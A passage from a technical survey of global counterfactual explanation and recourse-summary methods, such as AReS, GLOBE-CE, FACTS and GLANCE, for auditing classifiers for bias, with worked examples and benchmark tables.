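$$\text{OPT}-c\;\le\;\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{k}\text{OPT}\;\le\;\frac{\text{OPT}}{e}$$

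Greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage, and at least 68% for a budget of four. Kavouras and colleagues describe maximum coverage as impossible to approximate efficiently, citing a 1998 theorem by Uriel Feige. That theorem shows only that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee more than about 63% in general, which greedy selection already achieves.

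But the guarantee holds only relative to other choices from the same pool. In the example with ten applicants, greedy selection with a budget of one makes the best choice from the pool and still misses 90% of the people a compromise would have covered.

The guarantee also requires that adding an action never makes the result worse, and that each action adds less as the selection grows. Coverage meets both conditions, but average cost, which Kavouras and colleagues calculate only over people who have a working action, does not. Suppose action A costs 1 and works for five of ten applicants, so the average cost is 1. Adding an action that costs 5 and works for the other five raises the average to 3, although it only improves people's options. Adding a third action that costs 2 and works for the same five lowers the average to 1.5. A procedure that minimized the average at each step would stop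 after the first action and leave half the applicants without a working action.

An auditor can restore the guarantee by setting a penalty, say 10, for leaving someone without a working action, and maximising the total saving compared with leaving everyone without one. Action A then saves 9 for each of five people, or 45. The action that costs 2 saves another 40. An extra action can never reduce this total, so greedy selection again reaches at least 63% of the best result from the list. However, the auditor has to justify the choice of 10.

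Maximising total coverage can also create a false impression of bias. Suppose a lender refuses 950 people in group A and 50 in group B, and the auditor can report only three actions. Three of the candidate actions work for 600, 250 and 60 different people in group A, and a fourth works for everyone in group B. Greedy selection picks the three actions for group A, which cover 91% of those refused but nobody in group B. A reader might conclude that the model offers group B no recourse, when the fourth action was left out only because it covers 10 fewer people than the third. Swapping the two would reduce total coverage by only one percentage point. An auditor comparing groups should give each group its own budget, or at least report coverage separately for each.

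### Tests on graph classifiers

The most direct test of selecting from local explanations involves models that classify graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Kosan and colleagues, 2023) compares GCFExplainer, a search designed for global explanations, with greedy selection from local ones.

A global explanation here is a small set of graphs that the model puts in the desired class. The distance between two graphs is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other, divided by the total number of nodes and edges in both. A selected graph covers an input if the distance between them is at most 0.1, which allows about six edits for two molecules with 15 atoms and 15 bonds each. Because coverage already limits distance, Huang and colleagues can maximise coverage alone and avoid the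 problem with average cost.

GCFExplainer searches an enormous space of graphs in which neighbours differ by one edit. It takes a random walk of 50,000 steps through this space, favouring graphs that the model is likely to put in the desired class, that cover many inputs or add to the existing coverage, and that the walk has already visited often. Occasionally it jumps back to an input graph, usually one that the current candidates cover poorly. It then greedily selects the final set from the most visited graphs.

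The baselines applied the same greedy selection to three other pools. Two came from the local explainers RCExplainer and CFF, and the third consisted of real graphs that already belonged to the desired class. With ten graphs selected, the coverage was:

| Dataset | RCExplainer | CFF | Real graphs | GCFExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 (anticancer activity) | 15.2% | 17.6% | 16.5% | 27.9% |
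| Mutagenicity | 32.0% | 30.4% | 29.0% | 37.1% |
| AIDS (activity against HIV) | 9.0% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| Proteins (enzymes) | 8.7% | 3.8% | 8.5% | 10.9% |

Huang and colleagues report that GCFExplainer improved coverage by 46.9% and reduced cost by 9.5% relative to RCExplainer, the best baseline. Both figures are averages of the relative changes on the four datasets. Coverage rose by an average of 6.4 percentage points, and GCFExplainer still left 63% to 89% of the graphs uncovered. The reduction in median cost ranged from 1% on AIDS to 19% on Proteins.

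One case from the AIDS data closely resembles that of the two loan applicants. Four molecules had similar structures, and the local explainers found a counterfactual two edits away from each. But the edits were in different places, so each counterfactual was more than five edits from the other molecules. GCFExplainer found a single counterfactual within four edits of all four molecules.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to local explanations, because the two local explainers could only remove edges, while GCFExplainer could also add edges, add or remove nodes and change node labels. Some of its advantage might come from these extra edits, but Huang and colleagues' tests suggest that they aren't enough by themselves. Without the part of the search that favours promising graphs, GCFExplainer's coverage fell below RCExplainer's on all four datasets, even though it could still make every kind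 of edit. A local explainer with the full range of edits would be a better baseline.

GCFExplainer's global search generated candidates faster than both local explainers on three datasets, but on Proteins it took two to three times as long.

Later results make the case against local pools less clear. *GCFX* also selects greedily from local counterfactuals, but it trains a neural network to generate several varied ones for each input graph. Its tests included GCFExplainer and CLEAR+, which combines another local generator, CLEAR, with greedy selection. Each method selected 20 graphs for the synthetic dataset and 50 for each of the others:

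| Dataset | CLEAR+: coverage | CLEAR+: cost | GCFExplainer: coverage | GCFExplainer: cost | GCFX: coverage | GCFX: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5Motif (synthetic) | 20.4% | 0.23 | 33.2% | 0.13 | 41.3% | 0.11 |
| Mutagenicity | 23.7% | 0.25 | 53.3% | 0.15 | 59.8% | 0.19 |
| AIDS | 11.4% | 0.28 | 27.3% | 0.17 | 31.9% | 0.21 |
| BBBP (entry to the brain) | 13.8% | 0.26 | 28.8% | 0.16 | 29.9% | 0.18 |

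GCFX had the highest coverage on every dataset, but its costs were 13% to 27% higher than GCFExplainer's on the three real datasets. On Mutagenicity, the two local pools differed by 36 percentage points in coverage, while GCFX and the global search differed by less than 7 points. A varied local pool can evidently contain good global explanations, so the quality of the pool may matter more than whether a local or global search produced it.

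The highest coverage comes from a method that changes the model itself. Zheng, He and Li (2026), in *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, train a classifier called GCSGNN together with a few shared edits. The classifier converts each graph into a list of numbers. An edit replaces a few of those numbers with fixed values, and a decoder turns the result back into a graph. These edits covered 80.3% of graphs on AIDS, 93.7% on BZR_MD and 99.8% on MUTAG, compared with 2.8%, 10.6% and 34.5% for GCFExplainer.

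These percentages can't be compared with those in the two tables, because Zheng and colleagues count any valid counterfactual, however far it is from the original graph. By their distance measure, GCSGNN's counterfactuals were about 1.6 to 2.6 times as far away as GCFExplainer's. More importantly for an audit, the method explains a model trained to have such explanations. Coverage fell sharply when Zheng and colleagues learned the edits only after training the classifier, which is what an auditor who receives a finished model has to do.

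### The dispute over clustering

Clustering avoids searching for combinations by dividing people into groups first, but its success depends on what counts as similar. Add two applicants to the lender's example. Applicants 1 and 2 are young and have low incomes, while 3 and 4 are older and have higher incomes. Applicant 3 is salaried and needs the same changes as applicant 1, and applicant 4 is self-employed and needs the same changes as applicant 2. Suppose everyone has to use their own group's action:

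| Groups | Action for each group | Applicants covered | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar people: 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | A local action from the group | 2 of 4 | 3 |
| Similar people: 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | (2, 2) | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| Similar changes: 1 and 3, 2 and 4 | (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 4 of 4 | 3 |

People with similar features, such as age and income, can be on different parts of the decision boundary. Dividing people into a few large clusters by these features and giving each cluster one action therefore produces actions that either require too much effort or fail for too many people. Kavouras and colleagues attribute this objection to Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanation Trees*. Kanamori and colleagues instead use a decision tree and choose its splits by how well the resulting actions work.

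Kavouras and colleagues disagree with Kanamori and colleagues less than they suggest when they describe their results as "contradicting the claims" of the other group. Both groups reject large clusters based only on people's features. GLANCE starts with many small clusters and merges those that are close in a combined measure of people's features and their candidate actions. In six of 12 comparisons with the tree method, GLANCE was at least as good on both coverage and cost and better on at least one of them. The tree method never beat GLANCE in this sense. This is evidence that a clustering method can work well, but it doesn't show how much the combined measure contributed, because the two algorithms differ in many other ways.

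The combined measure also depends on scale. The actions (3, 0) and (0, 3) differ by six steps, so if applicants 1 and 2 are 1 apart in their features, their combined distance is 7. Applicants 1 and 3 need the same action, so their combined distance is the distance between their features. If that distance is 5, the method merges applicants 1 and 3 first, but if it is 10, the method merges 1 and 2 first, as clustering by features alone would.

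Artelt and Gregoriades tested the choice of clusters more directly. They argued that clustering people by their features "is likely to fail" and proposed clustering them by the direction of their individual counterfactuals. They then applied three methods for finding a shared change to data on employees leaving a company and on law school admissions. Each method ran once on everybody together, once on clusters of similar people and once on clusters of similar changes. The table shows the share of people for whom the result worked:

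| Dataset | Method | No clusters | Similar people | Similar changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Artelt and Gregoriades | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| Employees | Warren and colleagues | 37% | 34% | 52% |
| Employees | Kanamori and colleagues | 98% | 95% | 86% |
| Law school | Artelt and Gregoriades | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Law school | Warren and colleagues | 6% | 9% | 3% |
| Law school | Kanamori and colleagues | 97% | 99% | 81% |

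Compared with no clustering, clustering by changes raised coverage in two of the six rows, lowered it in three and made no difference in one, although Artelt and Gregoriades write that it often improves coverage and cost significantly. Clustering similar people never changed coverage by more than three percentage points, so the predicted failure didn't appear. The tree method forms its own subgroups, which may explain why it did worse when the people had already been divided into clusters.

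Clustering by changes made Artelt and Gregoriades' method less demanding. On the employee data, it reduced the share of features that people had to change from 73% to 55%. The 98% coverage without clusters is less impressive given that it came from asking everyone to change nearly three-quarters of their features.

The results for Warren and colleagues' method give an auditor reason to be cautious about any single comparison. The method covered as little as 3% of people here, but between 78% and 100% in tests by Kavouras and colleagues, who used other datasets, allowed four actions, and wrote their own version of the method because they found the original instructions ambiguous.

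Clustering by changes has two practical drawbacks. It requires a counterfactual for every person before clustering can begin, so it saves none of the computation, as Artelt and Gregoriades acknowledge. When counterfactuals are tied, the solver's arbitrary choice between them can also determine which cluster an applicant joins.

Clusters based on changes also can't give people good reasons for the changes they receive. Kanamori and colleagues give the example of two employees, both over 35 and both in sales, whose company wants to keep them from leaving. The company offers one a $12,000 raise and transfers the other to human resources, and the second employee asks why. The cluster can't supply a good answer, because its members need only have the transfer in common. For the same reason, a new employee can't be placed in a cluster until someone has computed a counterfactual for them.

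## Searching directly for group-wide rules

Unlike a cluster of similar changes, a rule specifies which people it applies to. The methods below search for rules from the start and score each candidate on everyone the model refused. They can therefore pick a shared action that isn't the smallest change for any individual, such as the compromise between the salaried and the self-employed applicant. But they can pick only from the candidates they generate, and generating enough good ones in a reasonable time has been difficult.

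### AReS

Rawal and Lakkaraju's AReS (2020) produces a two-level summary. The outer level names a group, and the inner level gives one or more rules for people in it, such as "if savings are below £5,000, raise them to between £10,000 and £15,000". The condition and the change in each rule must involve the same features. An auditor can choose the features that define the groups, such as sex or race, or leave that choice to the algorithm.

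Suppose a lender refuses 45 women and 55 men, and AReS returns the three rules below. Nobody matches more than one rule. The size of a change is the number of savings bands a person moves up, or 1 for a change of job.

| For | If | Change to | People who match | Decisions reversed | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Savings under £5,000 | £10,000 to £15,000 | 30 | 24 | 2 |
| Women | Temporary job | Permanent job | 10 | 9 | 1 |
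| Men | Savings under £5,000 | £5,000 to £10,000 | 40 | 36 | 1 |

The rules reverse 69 of the 100 refusals, so their coverage is 69%. (Rawal and Lakkaraju use "coverage" for the 80 people who match a rule, whether or not it works.) The average size of the change for those 69 people is 1.35. Among them, women need larger changes than men, 1.73 on average against 1.00, but a larger share of the refused women have a rule that works, 73% against 65% of the refused men.

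To find candidate conditions, AReS first divides continuous features into bins. It then runs apriori, an algorithm that lists every combination of values shared by at least a chosen proportion of people (1% in Rawal and Lakkaraju's experiments). Apriori starts with single values and extends only those that meet this threshold, since a combination can't be more common than any of its parts.

From these conditions, AReS looks for the set of rules R with the highest score:

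$$\lambda_1[U_1-\text{wrong}(R)]+\lambda_2\,\text{matched}(R)+\lambda_3[U_3-\text{cost}(R)]+\lambda_4[U_4-\text{size}(R)]$$

Here "wrong" is the number of people for whom a rule fails, and "matched" is the number who match any rule. "Cost" is the total difficulty of the features that change, and "size" is the total amount by which they change. The constants U keep every term positive, and the weights λ set how much each term counts. Rawal and Lakkaraju limited each summary to 20 rules, 10 groups and 7 conditions per rule.

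If all the weights are 1 and every feature has a difficulty of 1, the example scores 80 − 11 − 3 − 4 = 62, leaving out the constants. Suppose we add a rule that men in temporary jobs should find permanent ones, and it matches ten men but works for only three. The score rises to 63, because the ten extra matches outweigh the seven failures and the cost of the rule. The weights therefore determine how much bad advice a summary may contain. The cost terms also count each rule once, however many people it applies to, so a two-band increase in savings lowers the score by the same amount whether 30 people or three have to make it.

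Rawal and Lakkaraju proposed estimating each feature's difficulty by asking experts which of two features is harder to change. In their model, the probability that an expert picks feature i over feature j is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

where β is the difficulty. If 80% of experts say income is harder to change than the number of bank accounts, the two difficulties differ by ln 4, or about 1.4. The answers determine only such differences. Adding 1 to every difficulty would leave all the probabilities the same but would make a rule that changes two features look worse beside a rule that changes one. In the experiments, random numbers stood in for the experts' answers.

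### What the AReS guarantee is worth

Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, so AReS uses an approximate local search. It starts with the best single rule, then adds, removes or swaps rules as long as the score improves enough. Greedy selection's 63% guarantee doesn't apply here, because adding a rule that fails can lower the score. Rawal and Lakkaraju cite a weaker guarantee, that the search reaches at least this share of the best possible score:

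$$\frac{1}{k+2+1/k+\delta}$$

With k = 3 limits and a small δ, that is just under 19%. They deduce that if everyone has some recourse, AReS gives wrong advice to at most 81% of the people who were refused.

With equal weights, even a summary with no rules scores at least 20/21, or about 95%, of the maximum, so it easily satisfies this weak guarantee. It scores this high because the constant U₁ is 20 times the number of people refused, while the "matched" term can never exceed that number.

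The theorem also requires each limit to form a matroid. If two sets of rules both respect a limit and one is larger, it must be possible to add some rule from the larger set to the smaller without breaking the limit. The limit of ten groups fails this test. Suppose one set has ten rules for ten different groups, and another has eleven rules that share ten other groups. Both sets are allowed, but adding any of the eleven rules to the smaller set would give it an eleventh group.

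AReS's measured results matter more than its guarantee, and they varied. With random forests, its rules worked for 97% of the affected people in the bail data but only 40% in German Credit. Optimising over the whole population can also still lead to false conclusions. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that AReS can hide a real bias or report one that doesn't exist, especially for groups with little data. They recommend running it several times with different settings, showing the success rate of every rule, and treating an apparent bias as a reason to investigate further.

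### Fast AReS

When Ley and colleagues implemented AReS in 2022, they found that the number of candidate rules was the main obstacle. Each rule combines a group, a condition and a change, so n mined conditions can produce almost n³ rules, or up to a billion from a thousand conditions. Raising apriori's threshold shortens the list, but no selection of rules from that list can work for more people than the whole list does.

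Continuous features make the problem worse because they have to be split into bins. With few bins, the rules require unrealistically large changes. Using many bins makes apriori take too long, and each combination then describes fewer people. If three unrelated features each have ten equally full bins, a combination of one bin from each describes only 0.1% of people, below even a 1% threshold.

Ley and colleagues' improved version, known as Fast AReS, reduces the work at each stage:

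- Before combining conditions, it can discard those whose set of features appears only once in the list, since no other condition could serve as the change. This produces the same rules sooner. If half the conditions remain, the number of pairings between a condition and a change falls to a quarter.
- Alternatively, it can combine only groups and conditions, then look in the data for the values that other people have for the same features. These values become the possible changes. This works much better for continuous features.
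- It scores only some of the rules. On German Credit, one setting produced 119,708 rules in 40 seconds. Scoring them all took 300 seconds and showed that together they worked for 84% of refused applicants, but the rules scored in the first 5 seconds already reached 84%.
- It can then sort the scored rules by how many people each one works for and pass only the best to the final search, which is the slowest stage.

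Within five minutes, Fast AReS reached coverage that had taken the original AReS 45 minutes on German Credit and over 18 hours on HELOC. Those runs involved only 162 and 3,882 refused applicants, respectively. At the 5 seconds per search assumed earlier, explaining all 3,882 HELOC applicants separately would have taken about 5.4 hours, less than a third of the time the original AReS took. The original AReS therefore did little to address the objection that aggregation requires too much computation.

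In their version of the original, Ley and colleagues also left out the published algorithm's swaps and repeated runs, which had made little difference to the results. They gave cost no weight in these experiments and tested the rules on the same data they had used to find them.

The shortcuts also disadvantage small groups in an audit of bias. Sorting rules by the number of people they help favours large groups, just as maximising total coverage does, and the mining threshold can exclude small groups altogether. In the final German Credit run that took its changes from the data, each "if" condition also had to hold for at least 48% of people. A group making up 30% of applicants could not have appeared in the summary unless the auditor had named it in advance.

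### One action for each leaf of a tree

A person can match several AReS rules or none. Kanamori and colleagues' counterfactual explanation trees avoid this by using a decision tree to assign each person to exactly one leaf, and each leaf has one action. For the company where the two employees described earlier work, Kanamori (2022) gives a small tree in which employees who work overtime stop doing so, and the others get the raise or the transfer depending on their performance rating.

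The algorithm looks for a tree with a low average "invalidity", which for one person and one action is

$$\text{cost}+\gamma\times\text{failure}$$

where failure is 1 if the action doesn't work and 0 if it does. Suppose costs run from 0 to 1, and the choice for a leaf is between an action that costs 0.3 and works for 80% of its members and one that costs 0.6 and works for everyone. With γ = 1, the average scores are 0.5 and 0.6, so the first action wins and a fifth of the leaf gets advice that fails. With γ = 2, the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, and the second wins. An auditor who changes γ has to run the search again.

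The search is slow because it nests one optimisation inside another. It repeatedly changes the tree at random and keeps the changes that help. Each new split changes who is in a leaf, so the algorithm then has to find the best shared action for the new members. In tests reported in *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026), the search took about 2.5 to 7 minutes on three smaller datasets. On the Adult dataset, both the search and AReS exceeded the one-hour limit.

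Chatzis and colleagues replaced the random search with an exact one called SOGAR. It first computes and stores the cost and success of every candidate action for every refused person, so it never has to query the model again. The total cost of a tree is the sum of the costs in its two branches, and the same is true of its failures. The algorithm can therefore use dynamic programming, which means solving small subtrees once, storing the solutions and combining them into larger trees.

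SOGAR also doesn't need γ. It returns every tree that no other tree beats on cost or failures without doing worse on the other, so the auditor can see the whole trade-off. On Adult, this took between 13 and 21 minutes, depending on the model. The trees are optimal only for the chosen depth, bins and candidate actions, and by default each action changes at most three features. Storage also limits the method, since with 10,000 candidate actions it would have to store about 192 million results for the 19,199 refused people in the Adult audit.

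In that audit, Chatzis and colleagues examined a model that gave the unfavourable prediction to 86.5% of women and 55.1% of men. SOGAR returned 4,142 trees, and women had the higher average invalidity in 96.4% of them. The average gap was 0.093, of which 0.070 came from failures and 0.023 from cost. But among the trees with few failures overall, the actions failed less often for women than for men. An auditor who saw only one of those trees and looked only at failures could have concluded that the model disadvantaged men.

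The gap measures how well shared actions work, not the least each person would have to do, so it isn't a recourse bias in the strict sense. Each leaf had to contain at least 500 people, so the trees could not isolate smaller groups. Chatzis and colleagues warn that a summary may confuse bias in the data with bias in the model. They also call aggregating local actions "costly and often inconsistent", but their experiments don't test this claim, because all five methods they compared with SOGAR produce group-wide explanations.

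### Rules from an imitation of the model

*Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) introduces T-CREx, which gets its candidate rules from a surrogate, a simple decision tree trained to imitate the model. Each node of the tree describes a box of inputs, such as "married, with a degree, aged 40 to 51". T-CREx keeps a box if it contains at least 2% of the data and the model gives the desired decision to at least a set share of the people in it, such as 90%. It then discards any box that lies inside another one it kept.

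The edges of the remaining boxes divide the input space into a grid. Everyone in the same grid cell has to change the same features to reach a given box, so T-CREx tests one point per cell and assigns the whole cell to the box that needs the fewest changes. If two boxes tie, it chooses the one that contains more people. A second tree merges neighbouring cells assigned to the same box into "metarules", which define the group each rule applies to.

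Under T-CREx's rules for the Adult data, an unmarried 45-year-old who has no degree and works 35 hours a week would have to marry and get a degree while staying between 40 and 51 and working no more than 40 hours. At 55, the same person would also have to work at least 41 hours. An ordinary counterfactual explanation would leave out the conditions on age and hours.

Bewley and colleagues ran T-CREx on nine datasets, with ten splits of each, in a total of under five seconds. AReS took nearly a minute per person on HELOC alone. T-CREx's speed depends on keeping the number of boxes small. Four boxes and ten features could produce a grid of up to 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) cells, so the program stops if the grid has more than 100,000 cells.

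The surrogate can mislead an auditor because its rules, like a copied model, can be accurate overall but wrong for a whole subgroup. A rule with 95% accuracy could fail for every member of a minority that makes up 5% of its box. The 2% minimum can also hide small regions where the model behaves differently.

T-CREx measures a rule's accuracy on people who already satisfy it, not on people who have changed to satisfy it. Most married graduates might have substantial savings, and the model might approve them partly for that reason. A refused applicant who marries and gets a degree may still have no savings. If the surrogate didn't split on savings, the rule will look reliable but fail for this applicant. An auditor can check for this by changing refused applicants' features to satisfy each rule and querying the real model.

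Counting changed features also ignores the size of each change, so T-CREx ranks one change, however large, above two small ones. On three of the nine datasets, at least one combination of settings produced no valid rule. T-CREx can't exclude impossible advice either. In a diabetes dataset, one rule required people to be aged 30 or under, and several older patients already met its other condition, so they could satisfy the rule only by becoming younger. The rule is useless to those patients, but an auditor can learn from it that age affects the prediction.

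### Comparing groups under several definitions of fairness

*Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) introduces FACTS, a method that looks for subgroups in which the same actions work better for one sex or race than for the other. Its designers thought that comparing average costs was too crude. In their example, a model refuses promotion to five employees of each of two races. The average cost is 2.0 for the first race and 2.2 for the second, but the second average is higher only because one employee has a cost of 6. If nobody can realistically manage a cost above 2, 60% of the first race can win promotion, compared with 80% of the second, so the first race is at a disadvantage despite its lower average cost.

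FACTS therefore offers several definitions of fair recourse:

| Definition | What should be equal in the two groups |
|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness | The share of people who can obtain the favourable decision |
| Equal choice | The number of actions that each work for at least a set share |
| Equal effectiveness within budget | The share who can obtain it at or below a set cost |
| Equal cost of effectiveness | The lowest cost at which a set share can obtain it |
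| Fair trade-off | The share who can obtain it, at every level of cost |
| Equal mean recourse | The average lowest cost among those with an action that works |

Most of these definitions have a "micro" version, in which each person uses whichever action suits them best, and a "macro" version, in which everyone in the group has to use the same action, as they would if a company offered only one training course. The first two definitions don't depend on how hard each action is, which helps when nobody can say whether changing jobs is harder than working longer hours.

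FACTS finds subgroups by listing combinations of features common among the refused members of both groups, and it takes its actions from combinations common among approved people. It applies every suitable action to everyone in a subgroup and counts the successes separately for each sex or race. Within a subgroup, an action has the same difficulty score for everybody, so a badly chosen score affects both groups alike, a protection that averages of individual counterfactuals lack.

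Kavouras and colleagues tested FACTS on a logistic regression trained on the Adult data. Among married, full-time clerical workers with an unfavourable prediction, moving to an executive job with overtime would give 72% of the men a favourable one. No action reached the required 70% success rate among the women, so FACTS gave the subgroup an unfairness score of infinity.

A score like this can depend heavily on the definition of fairness and the threshold. Another subgroup, white married clerks working full time in the private sector, ranked first for unfairness under equal choice because men had six more actions that met the 70% threshold. Under equal effectiveness, it ranked 10,063rd, with a difference of 0.0004 between the sexes. In a third subgroup, never-married white people in their forties, FACTS computed an infinite bias against men because one action worked for 70.49% of the women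 and none reached 70% for the men. At a threshold of 71%, no action would have qualified for either sex.

*FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) takes this kind of audit further by restricting which changes count as possible. It uses a graph to represent feasible changes and measures fairness for whole groups and for subgroups with similar counterfactuals.

Searching thousands of subgroups also makes chance findings likely. FACTS includes a statistical test for its fair trade-off definition, but with 50 people of each sex, the test rejects fairness at the 5% level only if the gap reaches 27 percentage points. The gap between the male and female clerks could be just over two points, since FACTS reported only that no action reached 70% for the women. Even a test with a 5% error rate would flag about 500 of 10,000 subgroups in a model that treated both sexes alike. An auditor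 should therefore use one part of the data to find suspicious subgroups and another to test them.

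## Searching directly for shared directions and small sets of actions

Much of the work in AReS and FACTS is listing combinations of features that describe groups of people. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE skip that step and look for changes that work for many people, whatever those people have in common. Each person then uses the easiest change that works for them. GLOBE-CE finds a shared direction and varies how far each person moves along it, while GLANCE finds a short list of fixed actions.

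### One direction, with a separate distance for each person

A single fixed action that works for everybody has to be large enough for the person furthest from the decision boundary, so everyone else has to change more than they need to. Ley and colleagues avoid this by fixing only the direction δ and giving each person j their own multiplier:

$$x'_j=x_j+k_j\,\delta$$

The lender approves applicants when income plus half of savings reaches 50. The smallest straight-line change for an applicant who scores 35 is 12 more income and 6 more savings, and for one who scores 45 it is 4 and 2. These changes point in the same direction. If both applicants must make the same change along it, each has to move a distance of 13.4. Scaling the change for each applicant reduces the average distance to 8.9. On a flat boundary, a single direction scaled this way gives everyone their smallest possible change.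 Ley and colleagues note that one direction is guaranteed to be optimal only on flat boundaries.

GLOBE-CE finds its direction by random sampling. It picks some features at random, draws a random change to each, and scales the result to a set size. It repeats this many times, applies every candidate to all the refused people, and keeps the one that reverses the most decisions. If the auditor wants several directions, GLOBE-CE selects them greedily. Finally, it tries about 1,000 multipliers of each chosen direction on every person and records the smallest one that reverses the decision. For 10,000 people and one direction, this last step takes 10 million queries to the model, a twentieth of the 200 million that Growing Spheres might need.

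The multipliers also produce a curve of coverage against average cost. Suppose four refused applicants need changes of 2, 3, 5 and 10 along the chosen direction. With a limit of 3, coverage is 50% at an average cost of 2.5. Raising the limit to 5 gives 75% at 3.3, and raising it to 10 gives 100% at 5. The auditor can see the whole curve before choosing a limit, whereas AReS and the counterfactual trees require the auditor to set the relative importance of cost and coverage before the search. Plotting a curve for each group also shows which group is worse off at each level of cost.

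### How the sampling cost affects the direction

GLOBE-CE chooses the direction by its coverage at one cost, then calculates how far each person has to move along it. The cost used can affect which direction is chosen. In the earlier example, the lender gave income and debt different weights for two applicants. If i and d are steps of extra income and reduced debt, the salaried applicant needs 2i + d to reach 6, and the self-employed applicant needs i + 2d to reach 6.

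| Cost at which GLOBE-CE samples | Directions with the most coverage | Average cost after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None works for anybody | No basis for a choice |
| 3 | Income only, or debt only (one applicant) | 4.5 |
| 4 | Equal steps of both (two applicants) | 4.0 |
| 5 | Anything from 20% to 80% income (two applicants) | 4.0 to 4.2 |

If the sampling cost is too low, the method favours the applicants who are easiest to help. If it is too high, many directions tie and the method may not pick the best one. The search is fast enough for an auditor to repeat it at several costs and compare the curves. But even the best single direction has an average cost of 4.0, while each applicant's minimum is 3.0.

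Sampling also adds luck to comparisons between groups, because one group's sample may happen to include a better direction. Ley and colleagues recommend testing the same random candidates on both groups to avoid this. They also suggest applying each group's chosen direction to the other group. If women need to go twice as far as men along the men's direction, but only slightly further along their own, the two groups need different changes to alter the model's decision.

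### Turning a direction into if-then rules

A direction is easy to interpret for numerical features, where it might mean adding £1 of savings for every £2 of extra income. Adding half a unit to someone's type of employment has a less clear meaning. Models usually represent such a feature as a set of columns, one for each possible value, with a 1 in the column for the person's value and 0 in the others. GLOBE-CE adds a multiple of the direction to these columns and assigns the person the value whose column then holds the largest number.

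Ley and colleagues proved that the result is always a set of if-then rules with a single destination. Let δ_max be the largest entry in the direction and δ_i the entry for the person's current value. The current value's column becomes 1 + kδ_i, and the column with the largest entry becomes kδ_max. The person therefore switches when

$$k>\frac{1}{\delta_{\max}-\delta_i}$$

In one of the paper's examples, a feature has four values and the direction is (0, −1, 1, ½). The third entry is the largest, so everyone who switches ends up with the third value. People with the second value switch once the multiplier k exceeds ½, those with the first once it exceeds 1, and those with the fourth once it exceeds 2. Increasing k can add rules to the list but never removes any.

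This lets an auditor read a direction as a list of rules that grows with cost. For the categorical features in German Credit, Ley and colleagues give this list, in which F1 to F4 stand for a feature's possible values:

| Feature | Rule added | Extra coverage | Average cost for those people | Total coverage | Overall average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account status | F2 to F4 | 33.5% | 1.00 | 33.5% | 1.00 |
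| Account status | F3 to F4 | 2.5% | 1.00 | 36.0% | 1.00 |
| Account status | F1 to F4 | 45.2% | 1.00 | 81.2% | 1.00 |
| Telephone | F2 to F1 | 2.5% | 1.80 | 83.7% | 1.02 |
| Employment | Any other value to F4 | 10.2% | 1.95 | 93.9% | 1.12 |

Changing account status alone reverses 81.2% of the refusals. Each changed category counts as 1, so the average of 1.80 in the fourth row means that most of the people added in that row had to change something besides their telephone entry. The chart summarizes well what the model responds to, and it includes the shares of people, which were missing from the set of rules that participants in Ley and colleagues' user study misread.

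But because a direction has only one destination, it can't move some people from the first value to the second and others from the third to the fourth. If a model treats the same job type differently in two industries, an auditor would need at least two directions to see the difference.

### Results against AReS

For the comparison with AReS and Fast AReS, Ley and colleagues divided each numerical feature into ten equal bins and set the cost of moving one bin, or changing one category, at 1. GLOBE-CE sampled its directions at a cost of 2 and multiplied them by up to 5. Each cell below gives coverage, average cost and computing time:

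| Method | German Credit, neural network | COMPAS, XGBoost | HELOC, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AReS | 73%, 1.6, 2,712 s | 45%, 1.9, 205 s | 1.7%, 1.0, 9,999 s |
| Fast AReS | 72%, 1.43, 12.8 s | 83%, 1.9, 47.6 s | 28%, 2.1, 93.6 s |
| GLOBE-CE, one direction | 85%, 1.2, 2.3 s | 78%, 1.8, 9.6 s | 58%, 2.4, 4.7 s |
| GLOBE-CE, three directions | 90%, 1.1, 2.6 s | 91%, 1.4, 12.4 s | 80%, 2.4, 5.6 s |

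The speed is the most impressive result, since searching separately for each of the 4,323 people the HELOC model rejected would take hours. Coverage is harder to interpret. AReS has the lowest average cost on HELOC only because its rules worked for so few people, presumably those closest to the boundary. The 20% of people for whom none of the three directions worked may well have had recourse in another direction.

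A result missing from the table shows how much the random sample can matter. With XGBoost on German Credit, one direction covered 95% of refused applicants, but three directions covered only 83%. The greedy search picks the best single direction first, so three directions chosen from the same candidates must cover at least as many people as one. The two runs must therefore have differed in their samples or settings. An auditor who ran GLOBE-CE separately for men and women could easily mistake a difference of that size for bias.

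Ley and colleagues also tested GLOBE-CE on a linear model whose minimum costs they could calculate, and its costs came close to them. This confirms that the sampling works, but one direction is enough for a linear model because its boundary is flat. For curved boundaries, they suggest replacing random sampling with a better search. On HELOC, following a neural network's gradient, averaged over all the refused people, gave slightly better results. In principle, any algorithm that finds local counterfactuals could propose the directions.

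### GLANCE and its short list of actions

Kavouras and colleagues define a global explanation as a set C of at most s fixed actions. Let X be the refused people and X_C those for whom at least one action in C works. The coverage and average cost are

$$\text{eff}(C)=\frac{|X_C|}{|X|},\qquad \text{avc}(C)=\frac{1}{|X_C|}\sum_{x\in X_C}\;\min_{a\in C,\;a\text{ works for }x}\text{cost}(a,x)$$

and the task is to

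$$\text{minimise}\;\bigl(-\text{eff}(C),\;\text{avc}(C)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |C|\le s$$

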